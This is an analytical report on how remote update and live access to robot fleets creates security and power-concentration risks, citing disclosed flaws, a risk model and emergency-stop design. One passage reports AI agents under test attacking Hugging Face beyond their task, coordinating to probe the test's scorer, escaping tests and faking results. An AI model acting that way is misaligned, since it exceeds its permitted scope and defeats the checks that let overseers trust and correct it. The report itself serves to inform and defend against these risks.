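Remote access includes updates and live access, which lets the developer's staff or servers watch through the robot's cameras, read its data or move it whenever it is online. Repairs usually need only an update, but outsiders could get in through live access in most of the cases researchers made public in 2025 and 2026.

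### Openings in the developer's servers

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dogs without telling customers. An outsider could use it to locate the dogs and watch live video from any that were online, as Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports. The outsider could also take full control of a dog if its owner had kept the factory password. The researchers counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected to the service, according to CyberInsider. Most had Chinese internet addresses, but some were at universities such as MIT and Princeton.

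Two days after the researchers reported the flaw, Unitree cancelled the access key that made remote control possible, according to the flaw's public record, *CVE-2025-2894*. The company later said that it had shut down the service, that hackers had obtained the key illegally, and that its humanoids had a more secure version. Makris told Axios he couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to build a backdoor or had just programmed carelessly. Owners faced the same risk either way, because the service could give complete control to "the manufacturer, and anyone in possession of the correct API key", according to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

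In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) recorded ten minutes of the telemetry that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends without requesting consent. They found a message every five minutes describing the battery, joints and software. They suspected that the robot could also send sound and video but could not confirm it. At about 4.6 kilobytes, the messages are far too small to contain video. But the paper also reports a data rate of about one megabit a second for the connection, thousands of times what those messages need, and doesn't explain the difference. Any G1 with the same software would presumably send the same reports. Unitree later announced that it had fixed most of the security and network problems users had found, but it is unclear whether the telemetry has changed.

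In December 2025, speakers at the annual congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them remotely take over any G1 robot connected to the internet.

Other companies' servers have failed to check who owned which robot. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to extract the digital token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could control the machines and see their live video and floor plans. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reports that encryption had protected the data in transit but not on the servers.

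DJI said it had already been working on a fix, which it sent out in updates. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that some problems remained at the time, including a way to watch video without the security PIN. The company reportedly paid Azdoufal $30,000.

A similar mistake exposed many more vacuum cleaners from the American company SharkNinja. A researcher known as Tokay0 found that a digital certificate taken from one vacuum gave access to others, including their cameras, maps and Wi-Fi passwords (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). About 674,000 devices responded to a test command within 24 hours. SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July 2026.

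Azdoufal next examined Eilik and Eiliko, pocket-sized companion robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. The robots send each conversation to servers in Beijing, where an AI model writes the reply, and some of those servers didn't check who was connecting. Azdoufal could read about 13 million conversations according to Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026), or 8.3 million according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. He also found profiles of more than 31,000 children in the United States.

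He could also change what the robots said, and an attacker might have been able to do this to many of them at once. Between 61,500 and 68,000 robots had been active in the previous year. In a test with a reporter from The Verge, the altered robot called the reporter "Martha" and told him his parents had died in a car crash, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. A child might believe this from a trusted toy.

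Energize Lab gave The Verge no substantive answer for more than a month. It later apologised and said it had closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing the robots' answers and suspended their long-term memory, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*. Owners can't check these claims.

### Secrets that every robot shares

A fleet can also be vulnerable because all its robots share a password or key. New owners use Bluetooth to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree's robots. In 2025 Makris and Finisterre found that the company's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids all protected this connection with the same built-in keys. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could run any program on the robot. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without using Unitree's servers, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit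 Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains.

The number of robots at risk is uncertain. Unitree has reportedly shipped more than 37,000 robot dogs and humanoids, according to *How to break a robot* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant. That is a rough upper limit on the number affected, since an infection could spread only between robots that came close to one another.

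The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025, but it stopped replying in July, and they published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network until the fixes arrived. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum. Few households could hack their own robot, so most would need the developer's help.

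Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. In comparing it with the rest of the industry, they also said it had no built-in secrets, which contradicts their own findings.

Shared secrets are more dangerous when robots also keep a connection open to the developer. Yarbo sells robots that mow lawns and clear snow. In 2026 Makris found that they all had the same administrator password and a hidden channel for the company's engineers. *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*, by Sims, reports that Makris could view information from around 11,000 of them, see through their cameras and control them remotely. He could also restart a mower after somebody had pressed the emergency stop. Yarbo at first dismissed his warnings, then said it was investigating and had developed some fixes. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds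 to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* traces the problem to "legacy" design choices that gave anyone with one robot access to almost the whole fleet.

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a Hookii lawnmower, one of three other consumer robots they assessed in *Cybersecurity AI*. They gave an AI agent only the products' names and supervised its work. It helped them find 38 flaws in about seven hours, and they estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours. Nine of the flaws were in the mower, including a login shared by the whole fleet. Hookii's server still had its default administrator password. Together these flaws exposed 267 connected mowers, and the researchers confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

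### Faults that remote access did not create

The other two robots in that assessment were a powered exoskeleton from Hypershell, which helps people walk, and a window cleaner from HOBOT. Both accepted Bluetooth commands from any device in range, so someone nearby might be able to interfere with the exoskeleton's motors while someone is wearing it, or turn off the suction holding the cleaner to a window. Hypershell told the researchers that it wasn't accepting reports of security flaws.

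Disconnecting these robots from the developer would not correct their Bluetooth faults. An update could, provided the company was willing to write one.

The G1 flaws published in August 2026 were partly in the robot and partly on the developer's servers. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that Unitree's servers gave the key to a G1's Bluetooth connection to anyone with a free account, without checking whether they owned the robot. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who studied the G1 for about three months, combined this mistake with faults in the robot's software to take complete control of it from nearby. An attacker could spy through the G1, turn off its collision detection and use it to attack other G1s within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, so how far it would go in a warehouse is unknown.

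Unitree responded much better than it had in 2025. It added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The check protected robots from strangers without owners having to install anything. But the faults in the robot's own software needed an update. The Hacker News could not confirm that any released version contained the fix (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), so owners didn't know which version to install.

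### What the repairs show

The cases look different when sorted by whether the flaw would have existed without remote access.

| Robot | Robots within reach | Would the flaw exist without remote access? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 1,919 seen on the service | No | Unitree shut down the service |
| DJI Romo | Nearly 7,000 | No | Updates, with some flaws left open at first |
| Shark vacuums | About 674,000 responded | No | Patched in July 2026 |
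| Energize Lab companions | Up to 68,000 | No | The company says it closed the access |
| Yarbo mowers | About 11,000 | The shared password would, but not the worldwide reach | Fixes for some flaws |
| Hookii mower | 267 connected | Some local flaws would, but not the fleet-wide reach | None reported |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaw, 2025 | Any affected robot within Bluetooth range | Yes | Unitree announced fixes |
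| Unitree G1, August 2026 | Any G1 within Bluetooth range | The robot's own faults would, but not the servers' mistake | Server fixed; no confirmed update for the robot |
| Hypershell and HOBOT | Any unit within Bluetooth range | Mostly yes | None reported |

Every case with a large number of robots depended on a connection to the developer. DJI's servers could not have given a stranger access to the vacuums' cameras if they had never had that access themselves. Several companies closed such access quickly, but this does not show that remote access makes robots safer, because the repairs only removed one of the risks that remote access had created.

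Remote updates are most useful for faults inside the robot, such as those in Unitree's Bluetooth software, because few owners could fix these themselves. But although companies could send repairs quickly, several were slow to write them. In 2017 the security firm IOActive tested robots from several makers and demonstrated more than 50 flaws. Seven months after IOActive contacted the vendors, its researcher Lucas Apa told Fortune (2017) that there was little sign they had fixed the flaws. Mayoral-Vilches cites an earlier review in which robot flaws went unfixed for several years on average.

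A remote update channel lets a developer fix flaws faster if it is willing to, but some companies act only under pressure. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker (2025) found flaws affecting the entire fleet of Pudu, a Chinese maker of restaurant and delivery robots. Pudu ignored the researcher's emails until the researcher contacted its biggest customers.

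Overall, the cases support remote updates much better than permanent live access. Yarbo's engineers may have found it convenient to reach any mower at any time, but they could have sent out repairs without that access.

### Who finds the flaws

Several of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such flaws. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, whose products include a "Robot Immune System", and in the assessment of the three consumer robots he and his co-authors argue that manufacturers need more advanced defences of this kind. The co-authors include Laflamme, an outside collaborator of Alias Robotics, and Apa, who was still at IOActive nine years after he complained about unrepaired robots. IOActive (2026) reports that 30 of the 38 flaws are critical or high in severity, but the researchers assigned those ratings themselves. They never tested two of the exoskeleton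 flaws on a working device, and they based their comparison with human experts on an estimate.

This is a good reason to be careful about how severe they say the flaws are, but a weaker reason to doubt that they exist. The companies' own actions support many of the findings. Unitree and DJI paid rewards, SharkNinja issued a patch and Energize Lab apologised. Manufacturers also have an interest in making flaws seem small.

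The number of robots a researcher could have reached doesn't show how many were attacked. Reports of attacks are rare, although hackers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities in 2024, shouted slurs through their speakers and chased pets with them, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. In his 2025 study of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches cited a survey that found no major documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

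That is some comfort, but few people had humanoids then, and an intruder who only watches may never be noticed. Researchers may not always have been the first to get in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw that an outside computer had stayed connected to Hookii's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes, though it may have had permission. Hackers had already broken into one of Energize Lab's servers in March 2026. Azdoufal thought that only a single permission check kept them from the robots' software, though he found no evidence that they had changed it.

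### A fleet of 100,000 robots

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between better security fixes and the risk of a fleet-wide break-in. Suppose a developer has sold 100,000 robots. If owners install fixes by hand, some will do it late or never, and intruders compromise 1% of the robots each year, or 1,000. If the developer installs fixes remotely, intruders compromise only 0.1%, or 100. But each year there is also a probability p that someone breaks into the developer's system and takes over all 100,000 robots.

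With remote repairs, the average number of compromised robots in a year is 100 × (1 − p) + 100,000 × p. This equals 1,000 when p is about 0.9%.

| Yearly chance that the whole fleet falls (p) | Average compromised with remote repairs | Average compromised with repairs by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 1,000 |
| 0.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 2,100 | 1,000 |

At an annual risk of 0.9%, the two policies lead to the same average number of compromised robots per year. With repairs by hand, attackers compromise about 1,000 robots every year, give or take a few dozen if the attacks are independent. With remote repairs, they compromise only about 100 in most years, but roughly once in 111 years they compromise all 100,000. The chance of that happening at least once in ten years is nearly 9%.

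A developer can employ enough technicians to deal with 1,000 compromised robots spread over a year, but it can't send them to 100,000 homes in one night, and the robots might do their damage before anyone arrived. A hundred times as many compromised robots could therefore cause much more than a hundred times the harm. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding a disaster would reject remote repairs even at some values of p below 0.9%, although the repairs prevent 900 break-ins in an ordinary year.

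The break-even point is roughly the difference between the two ordinary rates, here 1% minus 0.1%, or about 0.9%. If careful owners kept their rate down to 0.2%, remote repairs would break even at a p of only about 0.1%. Fleet size does not change the break-even point, but a developer with a million robots could lose a thousand times as many at once as a developer with 1,000. A policy that suits a small company may therefore become too dangerous as its fleet grows.

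The example understates the case for remote repairs because it assumes that robots repaired by hand can't all be compromised together. The 2025 Bluetooth flaw suggests that an infection could spread from robot to robot, and it would reach more of them if many owners hadn't installed the repair. If this added a 0.3% yearly chance of losing the whole hand-repaired fleet, remote repairs would break even at a p of about 1.2%.

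The example also assumes that a break-in at the developer reaches every robot. If safeguards limited it to a tenth of the fleet, the break-even chance would rise to about 9%, and about 10,000 robots would be affected in the worst year. So the design of the update system could matter as much as the choice between remote and manual repairs.

### Whoever can replace the software can command the robot

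The same update service can deliver a program that stops a robot's hand from dropping plates or one that makes the robot follow a resident from room to room. The robot can use a signature to confirm that an update came from someone with the signing key, but it can't determine whether that person means well.

An update can add live access, which weakens the distinction between the two. A developer could sell a robot that nobody can steer remotely, then add remote steering in an update six months later. Owners can be sure a robot will stay free of live access only if something prevents the developer from adding it, or if they can examine and refuse the update that adds it.

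Yarbo's owners had neither protection. If an owner made the robot safer by changing the shared password or removing the engineers' hidden channel, Yarbo's next software update undid the change. Under the definition used earlier, Yarbo held the power to change the software and used it, perhaps unintentionally, to take back other powers from the owner.

An intruder can use updates in the same way. The US government's vulnerability database, the NVD, describes a flaw that lets outsiders alter updates for Unitree's Go2 and other models, and the robots accept the altered updates as genuine. Makris also warned in IEEE Spectrum that an attacker who got into a Unitree robot could block new software without the owner knowing. Both the developer and the owner would then have lost control of the robot, and neither could install the repair meant to remove the intruder.

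A cloud model gives the developer similar power without any update to the robot. Azdoufal changed the Eiliko robot's memory, voice and AI model on Energize Lab's servers without changing the program in the toy. Refusing every update would not have protected an owner.

In the example, p covers only intruders. Someone who doesn't trust the developer should add the chance that the developer will misuse the update service, or that a new owner or a government will make it do so. The US telecoms regulator implicitly accepted this risk with its waiver for updates to foreign robots. Accepting it is probably right for most households too, as long as the developer can't use the update service to give itself new powers.

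### What would settle the question

Comparing how quickly robots receive security fixes with and without automatic installation would show how much remote access helps. Developers would have to publish the share of robots running a fixed version 30 and 90 days after its release, separately for robots that update automatically and those whose owners decide. If owners installed urgent fixes almost as quickly, remote installation would prevent few break-ins and justify very little fleet-wide risk. The figures should also include the time from a researcher's report to the fix's release, since no robot can install the fix before then.

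The number of compromised robots per 1,000 in use each year would show how often intruders get in. The count should separate incidents by how the intruder entered and what they did, since moving a robot's arms is more serious than reading its battery level. The present evidence mostly covers robots that somebody could have reached, such as the 674,000 Shark devices, and includes little about how many anyone misused.

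The frequency of server breaches is the hardest quantity to measure. Between spring 2025 and October 2026, researchers reported security flaws that could let attackers into the fleets of at least seven makers: Unitree, Pudu, DJI, Hookii, Yarbo, SharkNinja and Energize Lab. If they had examined 500 makers over that year and a half, the rate would be about 0.9% a year, close to the break-even point in the example. If they had examined only 20, it would be about 23%. No one seems to know how many makers they examined and found secure. These rates also count flaws that attackers may never have used.

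There are too few humanoid makers to provide a reliable figure soon for p, the yearly chance of a fleet-wide breach. To be 95% confident that p was below 0.9%, they would need about 330 years of operation without such a breach, combined across all fleets. Thirty companies would take eleven years to reach that total, and their software would have changed many times by then. In the meantime, records from vacuum cleaners, cars and other connected machines could give a rough estimate if their makers had to report breaches.

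Patch rates would be much easier to collect, and many developers probably have them already. A company can calculate them from each robot's model and software version, without receiving any images from people's homes.

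## What happens if one party can command a whole fleet

An intruder has to steal a signing key to command a fleet, but the developer already has the key, and a government may be able to order the developer to use it. Better security would therefore not stop either of them. The greatest fear is that a company or a government could use robots to take over a country, or to stay in power after losing an election.

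### Why taking power needs many people

The argument that a large fleet could make this possible has three steps.

1. Nobody can seize a country alone. Somebody has to guard the buildings, arrest opponents and keep the electricity running, and any of these people can refuse.
2. Robots that obey one command centre could do this work, and they would not refuse unless somebody had built them to.
3. Whoever commands enough robots therefore needs far fewer people to agree, so control of millions of robots is political power, even if their buyers only wanted help with the laundry.

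In August 1991, plotters detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The more people a plot needs, the greater the chance that one of them could stop it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody, and one refusal or warning is enough to stop the plot. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about one chance in 23,000 of going ahead. If the plotters found people half as likely to refuse or warn somebody, the chance would still be less than 1%. But if robots cut the number of people to 20, the chance would be 82%. These figures are not a forecast, because real plots can survive some refusals and people often wait to see what others do. Still, they suggest that replacing people with robots could help a plotter much more than recruiting more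 loyal people.

The second step is currently the weakest, because humanoid robots still struggle with chores such as loading a dishwasher. They also need people to charge them, repair them and send them software, and those people could refuse too. How many would have to agree depends on the company. A chief executive would have to persuade only two engineers if those two could send an update to every robot.

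A government might not need a coup, because it could buy robots for ordinary jobs, such as guarding warehouses and patrolling stations, until they did much of the work of its police. A president who wanted to ignore a court ruling would then no longer need officers who were willing to ignore it too. Robots could be trained to refuse unlawful orders, as many soldiers are, but this wouldn't protect anyone from a president who could have the refusal removed in an update.

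### Musk's "robot army"

Elon Musk runs Tesla, a carmaker that is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. On a call with investors in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could remove him after he had built "this enormous robot army", and said he wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over it (AlphaStreet, *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

Musk was arguing for a pay package that would give him more shares. He held about 13% of the company and was seeking about 25%, according to Futurism. He told investors that a stake in the mid-20s percent range would be enough for this, while still letting shareholders fire him if he lost his mind.

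Musk clearly expected whoever controlled Tesla to have power over its robots. "Army" may have been a figure of speech, since on the same call he talked about robots performing surgery and ending poverty. He complained that many index funds follow the voting recommendations of two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which in his view lets these firms decide who runs a company. He has a point that limiting his influence would leave somebody else with more.

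Shareholders' power to fire Musk is a real safeguard, but they may care mainly about profit, and the people who live and work around the robots would have no vote. Removing a chief executive can also take weeks, while an update can reach a fleet overnight. Musk said on the call that a software update would turn millions of Tesla cars already on the road into self-driving ones. Optimus also used Grok, an AI model from another of his companies, to recognise and produce speech, so he might have kept some influence over the robots even after losing his job at Tesla.

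In 2025 Musk planned a production line for a million robots a year, then a later version at 10 million and another at 50 to 100 million. Production began in October 2026, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla did not say how many it had made. Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he told investors not to expect deliveries to other companies until around the end of 2027, because the robot's AI, reliability and working life still need improvement.

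The first robots will stay at Tesla, which plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, 易 reports. Tesla would develop and own the robots and employ everyone in the room, so no outsider could refuse an update or unplug a robot. This could well count as complete human control under the earlier definition, with one company holding all six powers.

### Harvesters that would not start

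The nearest precedent for commanding a fleet against the wishes of whoever holds it comes from farm machinery. In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, according to *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister. People connected to the dealership could track the machines by GPS. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that somebody had locked the machines remotely.

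This account rests largely on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. But DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, also said its machines had a remote lock in place.

The case is good evidence that a company can disable a machine remotely from another country, even when armed men have it. The lock was meant to stop thieves, and few people would object to its use in Melitopol. But it would also work against a farmer who had paid for the harvester and then fallen out with the manufacturer. DW mentions the concern that companies could disable such vehicles for any reason, though it gives no example of this happening.

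The harvester case provides much less evidence about remote command, because nobody drove the machines back to Melitopol or used them against the thieves. Locking a machine takes one short message, and the machine then only has to do nothing. To make a robot hold someone in a room, the commander would need either a connection that lasted for hours or a model that could handle a person fighting back without human help.

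The lock may not have lasted, because the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, the contact told CNN. Some American farmers had already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to avoid the company's repair restrictions, according to DW. An owner with time and expert help may be able to regain control of a machine that its manufacturer has locked.

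The ability to disable robots remotely could still give a company or a government political power, even if none of the robots could fight. Suppose one company's robots did a third of the lifting in a country's hospitals and care homes. If parliament were debating a law the company disliked, it would find a threat to switch off all the robots hard to ignore. The company would lose its customers' trust and its managers might go to prison, so it would probably make such a threat only in desperation. A foreign government at war with the country would have less to lose. This danger is more plausible than a robot coup, because it requires only that people come to depend on the robots and that somebody can switch them off.

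### When the order does not come from a person

A command from the developer's servers might not come from anybody at the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was outside their assigned task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part after finding a way to exchange messages, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results.

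Not all of this applies to robots. The agents had no bodies, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, so they already had the skills and tools for an attack. A model that runs on a household robot is usually smaller and does narrower work. METR also had to rely for much of its analysis on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so some details of the attack may be wrong.

But the incident does show that many AI agents with similar goals can work together in ways their developer did not intend. A fleet also runs many copies of similar software, often connected to the same servers. The greater risk may come from agents in the developer's offices and data centres. If a company lets them write updates, test them and decide which robots receive them, its managers may hold the signing key while understanding little of what they approve. People would then still have formal power to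 change the robots' software, but no longer full control.

This also makes a robot coup riskier for whoever attempts it. A plotter who replaced soldiers and officials with robots would have to trust the AI running them after removing many of the people who could have stopped it if it went wrong.

### What holds fleets back now

Nobody could take over a country with today's humanoids. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's figures suggest that the largest supplier, AgiBot, shipped roughly 14,000 of them. About 1,000 of AgiBot's robots should be working in a Chinese theme park chain by the end of the year.

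Most humanoids still go into entertainment, education and research. Only 13% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. A company that switched them all off would disrupt some shows and delay some research.

The number of humanoid robots will probably grow, but nobody knows how fast. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* cites a forecast of 500,000 shipments worldwide in 2030. Musk hopes Tesla alone will be building robots at a rate of one million a year by the end of 2027.

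Short battery life would matter less in a larger fleet because robots could take turns. If each one worked for four hours and charged for two, three robots could keep two at work day and night. Musk has said that Optimus could also work while plugged in. A plugged-in robot could guard a door or run a production line, but it couldn't chase someone down the street. All of these robots would still need electricity, which people could cut off.

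Limited skill is a more serious obstacle, and adding robots does not directly remove it. If one robot can't open a locked door, a thousand with the same skills can't either. But a larger fleet gives its developer more recordings to train on, and once one robot has learned to open the door, a software update can give the others the same skill. Skill could therefore improve much faster across a fleet than in an army, where every recruit needs training.

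Owners can unplug their robots even in a large fleet, but this protection works best when people have some warning and can manage without the robot. An update that took effect everywhere at three in the morning would give them no warning. Somebody whose mother needs the robot to get out of bed might leave it on even after hearing a worrying rumour. When the developer keeps the robots, as Tesla plans to do with its first ones, there is no separate owner to unplug them.

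Competition also limits what one company can do. AgiBot and Unitree together had about three-quarters of the market in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Vedomosti reports that their combined share was about 55% in the third quarter and that AgiBot alone had less than 29%. If these shares held, no single company could command most of the world's new humanoids.

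Competition offers much less protection against a government. The five largest suppliers accounted for 85% of shipments in that quarter, and all five are Chinese, so one government may be able to give orders to them all. A country that imported their robots could block the robots' connections to the suppliers' servers, but it would lose updates and cloud services. A population would have no such defence against its own government. One remedy is for public bodies to buy robots from several companies and keep them under separate commands, so that the police chief, for example, could not direct the robots that guard the courts.

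### A million owners and no recall

Without central command, nobody could turn a whole fleet against the public, but nobody could recall it either. Suppose a million people have robots that only they can control, and each year one owner in 100,000 uses a robot to seriously hurt somebody. That makes about ten attacks a year, which the police could investigate only after people had been hurt. If a central commander could prevent all ten, that benefit would have to be weighed against the risk of someone using central command to turn the fleet against the public.

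Suppose the commander of a million robots has a yearly probability p of turning the whole fleet against people. An average of 1,000,000 × p robots would then be misused each year, which is below ten only if p is less than one in 100,000. So the commander makes people safer on average only if it is less likely to misuse its power than a typical owner. A company with a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect might meet that standard. But nobody could confirm such a small probability from experience, and the people most eager to command a million robots may not be trustworthy.

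The average also leaves out whether society could still respond afterwards. The police, the courts and the press would still be there after an attack by one owner, but somebody who controlled a million robots might use them against those institutions first. This is a strong reason to accept some additional misuse by owners in return for a smaller risk of losing the institutions that can correct it.

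However, a million owners may be less independent than they seem. If most of them installed the same free AI model, whoever trained it could influence all their robots without holding a signing key. Owners could also join forces, and a few hundred people with robots might frighten a town. If a model proved dangerous, the authorities would have to find every owner who had installed it and persuade or force them to remove it.

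Recalling a robot requires only the power to stop it, so a public body could halt dangerous robots without being able to give them tasks or move their arms. That power would still need limits, such as requiring several bodies to agree before anyone can halt a whole fleet, because a sudden stop could strand patients or put pressure on a government. But on many of today's robots, anyone who can send an update to stop them can also send one that gives them new orders.

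## How a robot must be built for control to hold

For a public body to be able to halt dangerous robots but not otherwise command them, the stop order must reach each robot through a channel that can carry nothing else. A right to stop a robot or refuse an update also is worth little unless some part of the machine enforces it, even when the rest of the software is faulty or malicious.

### Stopping a robot that can't go limp

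Engineers sort stops into three categories, set out in the international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 and summarised by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three categories in an American standard and puts emergency stops in Category 1.

| Category | What the machine does | What happens to a balancing robot |
|---|---|---|
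| 0 | Loses power at once | It falls |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | It stays put if it has sat or lain down first |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | It stands for as long as its balance program works |

A factory arm bolted to the floor can usually lose power safely because brakes hold its joints. A humanoid with locked joints can still fall over, like a mannequin without its stand. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, advises designers to assume that a humanoid in this state is unstable.

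The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times the acceleration of gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 30-kilogram robot, about the weight of NEO, a drop of 0.9 metres gives 30 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 265 joules, the same as a five-kilogram bowling ball falling 5.4 metres. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kilograms, which gives about 583 joules for the same drop. The floor and the robot's joints would absorb part of the energy, and a soft covering would spread the impact, but Prather and Keller report that nearly all models have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A fallen robot could also trap a toddler underneath.

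Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the fail-passive gap, because ordinary safety engineering assumes that a machine without power is harmless. Working at Siemens, they put a Unitree G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell, where it picked up and put down a one-inch cube. If somebody crossed a curtain of light beams or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller wirelessly ordered the robot to stand still. The robot was also meant to stand still if the wireless link failed, and it could not resume until an operator reset the system by hand.

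Engineers can estimate failure rates for most of the emergency-stop chain. In the conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the controller has about five dangerous failures per billion hours, and a pair of switches then cuts the power. On the G1, a balance program does the job of those switches, but it runs on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has a comparable failure rate for the program.

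Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing when somebody presses the button. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a program on simulated stops to estimate the probability that a robot can stop safely from its current posture and movement. A safe stop means reaching a stable stance within a time limit without falling, hitting something or bending a joint too far. They then ran the program on a real G1. The program can stop the robot by itself when the estimated probability drops below a threshold that the designer chooses. A higher threshold makes the robot safer but interrupts its work more often, so a home robot might use a higher one when a child is in the room.

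Such programs work well but not perfectly. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a simulated G1 came to a stable stand in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, so about one in 28 failed. The trials started from recorded human movements unlike those in the training data, and many of these movements were presumably harder than washing up. The paper argues that in a fast run or a sharp turn, a controlled fall can be safer than forcing the robot to stay upright. Neura, a German company, says it designed its 80-kilogram humanoid with this in mind. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance and collapses onto itself if it can't.

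A good stop for a home robot would therefore have several stages. If somebody pressed the stop button while the robot was carrying a pan, a small safety computer would take over the motors, halt the arms and put both feet on the floor. The safety computer couldn't find somewhere to put the pan without the AI model, so the robot would hold it level until somebody took it, then sit down and cut its power. If the robot were already falling, the safety computer would fold it up and, if possible, direct the fall away from people.

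This stop still relies on software, so it doesn't meet the definition of complete human control. It can come close if the stopping program runs on its own computer and ordinary updates can't change it.

The stop must also work without the internet. An order from a phone app may travel through the developer's server before it reaches a robot in the same room, in which case it won't arrive if the router has failed or the developer has closed the account. The stop shouldn't depend on the AI model either, because the model may mishear the order or be the part that has gone wrong. A spoken "stop" is still useful, because somebody pinned against a wall can't reach a button on the robot's back, but a simple program on the safety computer could listen for that word.

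Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids links the part that stops the robot more closely to the AI model that controls it. The system interprets sensor data so that the robot stops only when conditions are unsafe, and an Nvidia executive told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This should prevent needless stops, but a fault in the AI model could spread to the safety part through any of these exchanges. The stop button should therefore work without them.

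A fleet-wide recall could use the same safety computer. The computer would accept a signed message whose only possible effect is to bring the robot to a safe stop and keep it waiting, so the sender couldn't use it to make a robot walk anywhere. Robots without a connection wouldn't receive it, so the authorities would still have to contact some owners by letter or telephone.

### Testing the stop, and the standard that is missing

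Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of this risk, because a balancing robot can fall even when every part is working, if the floor is wet or someone bumps into it. They propose testing what the robot does, for example by pushing it while it stands, having it carry different loads, and tipping it over to see how it lands.

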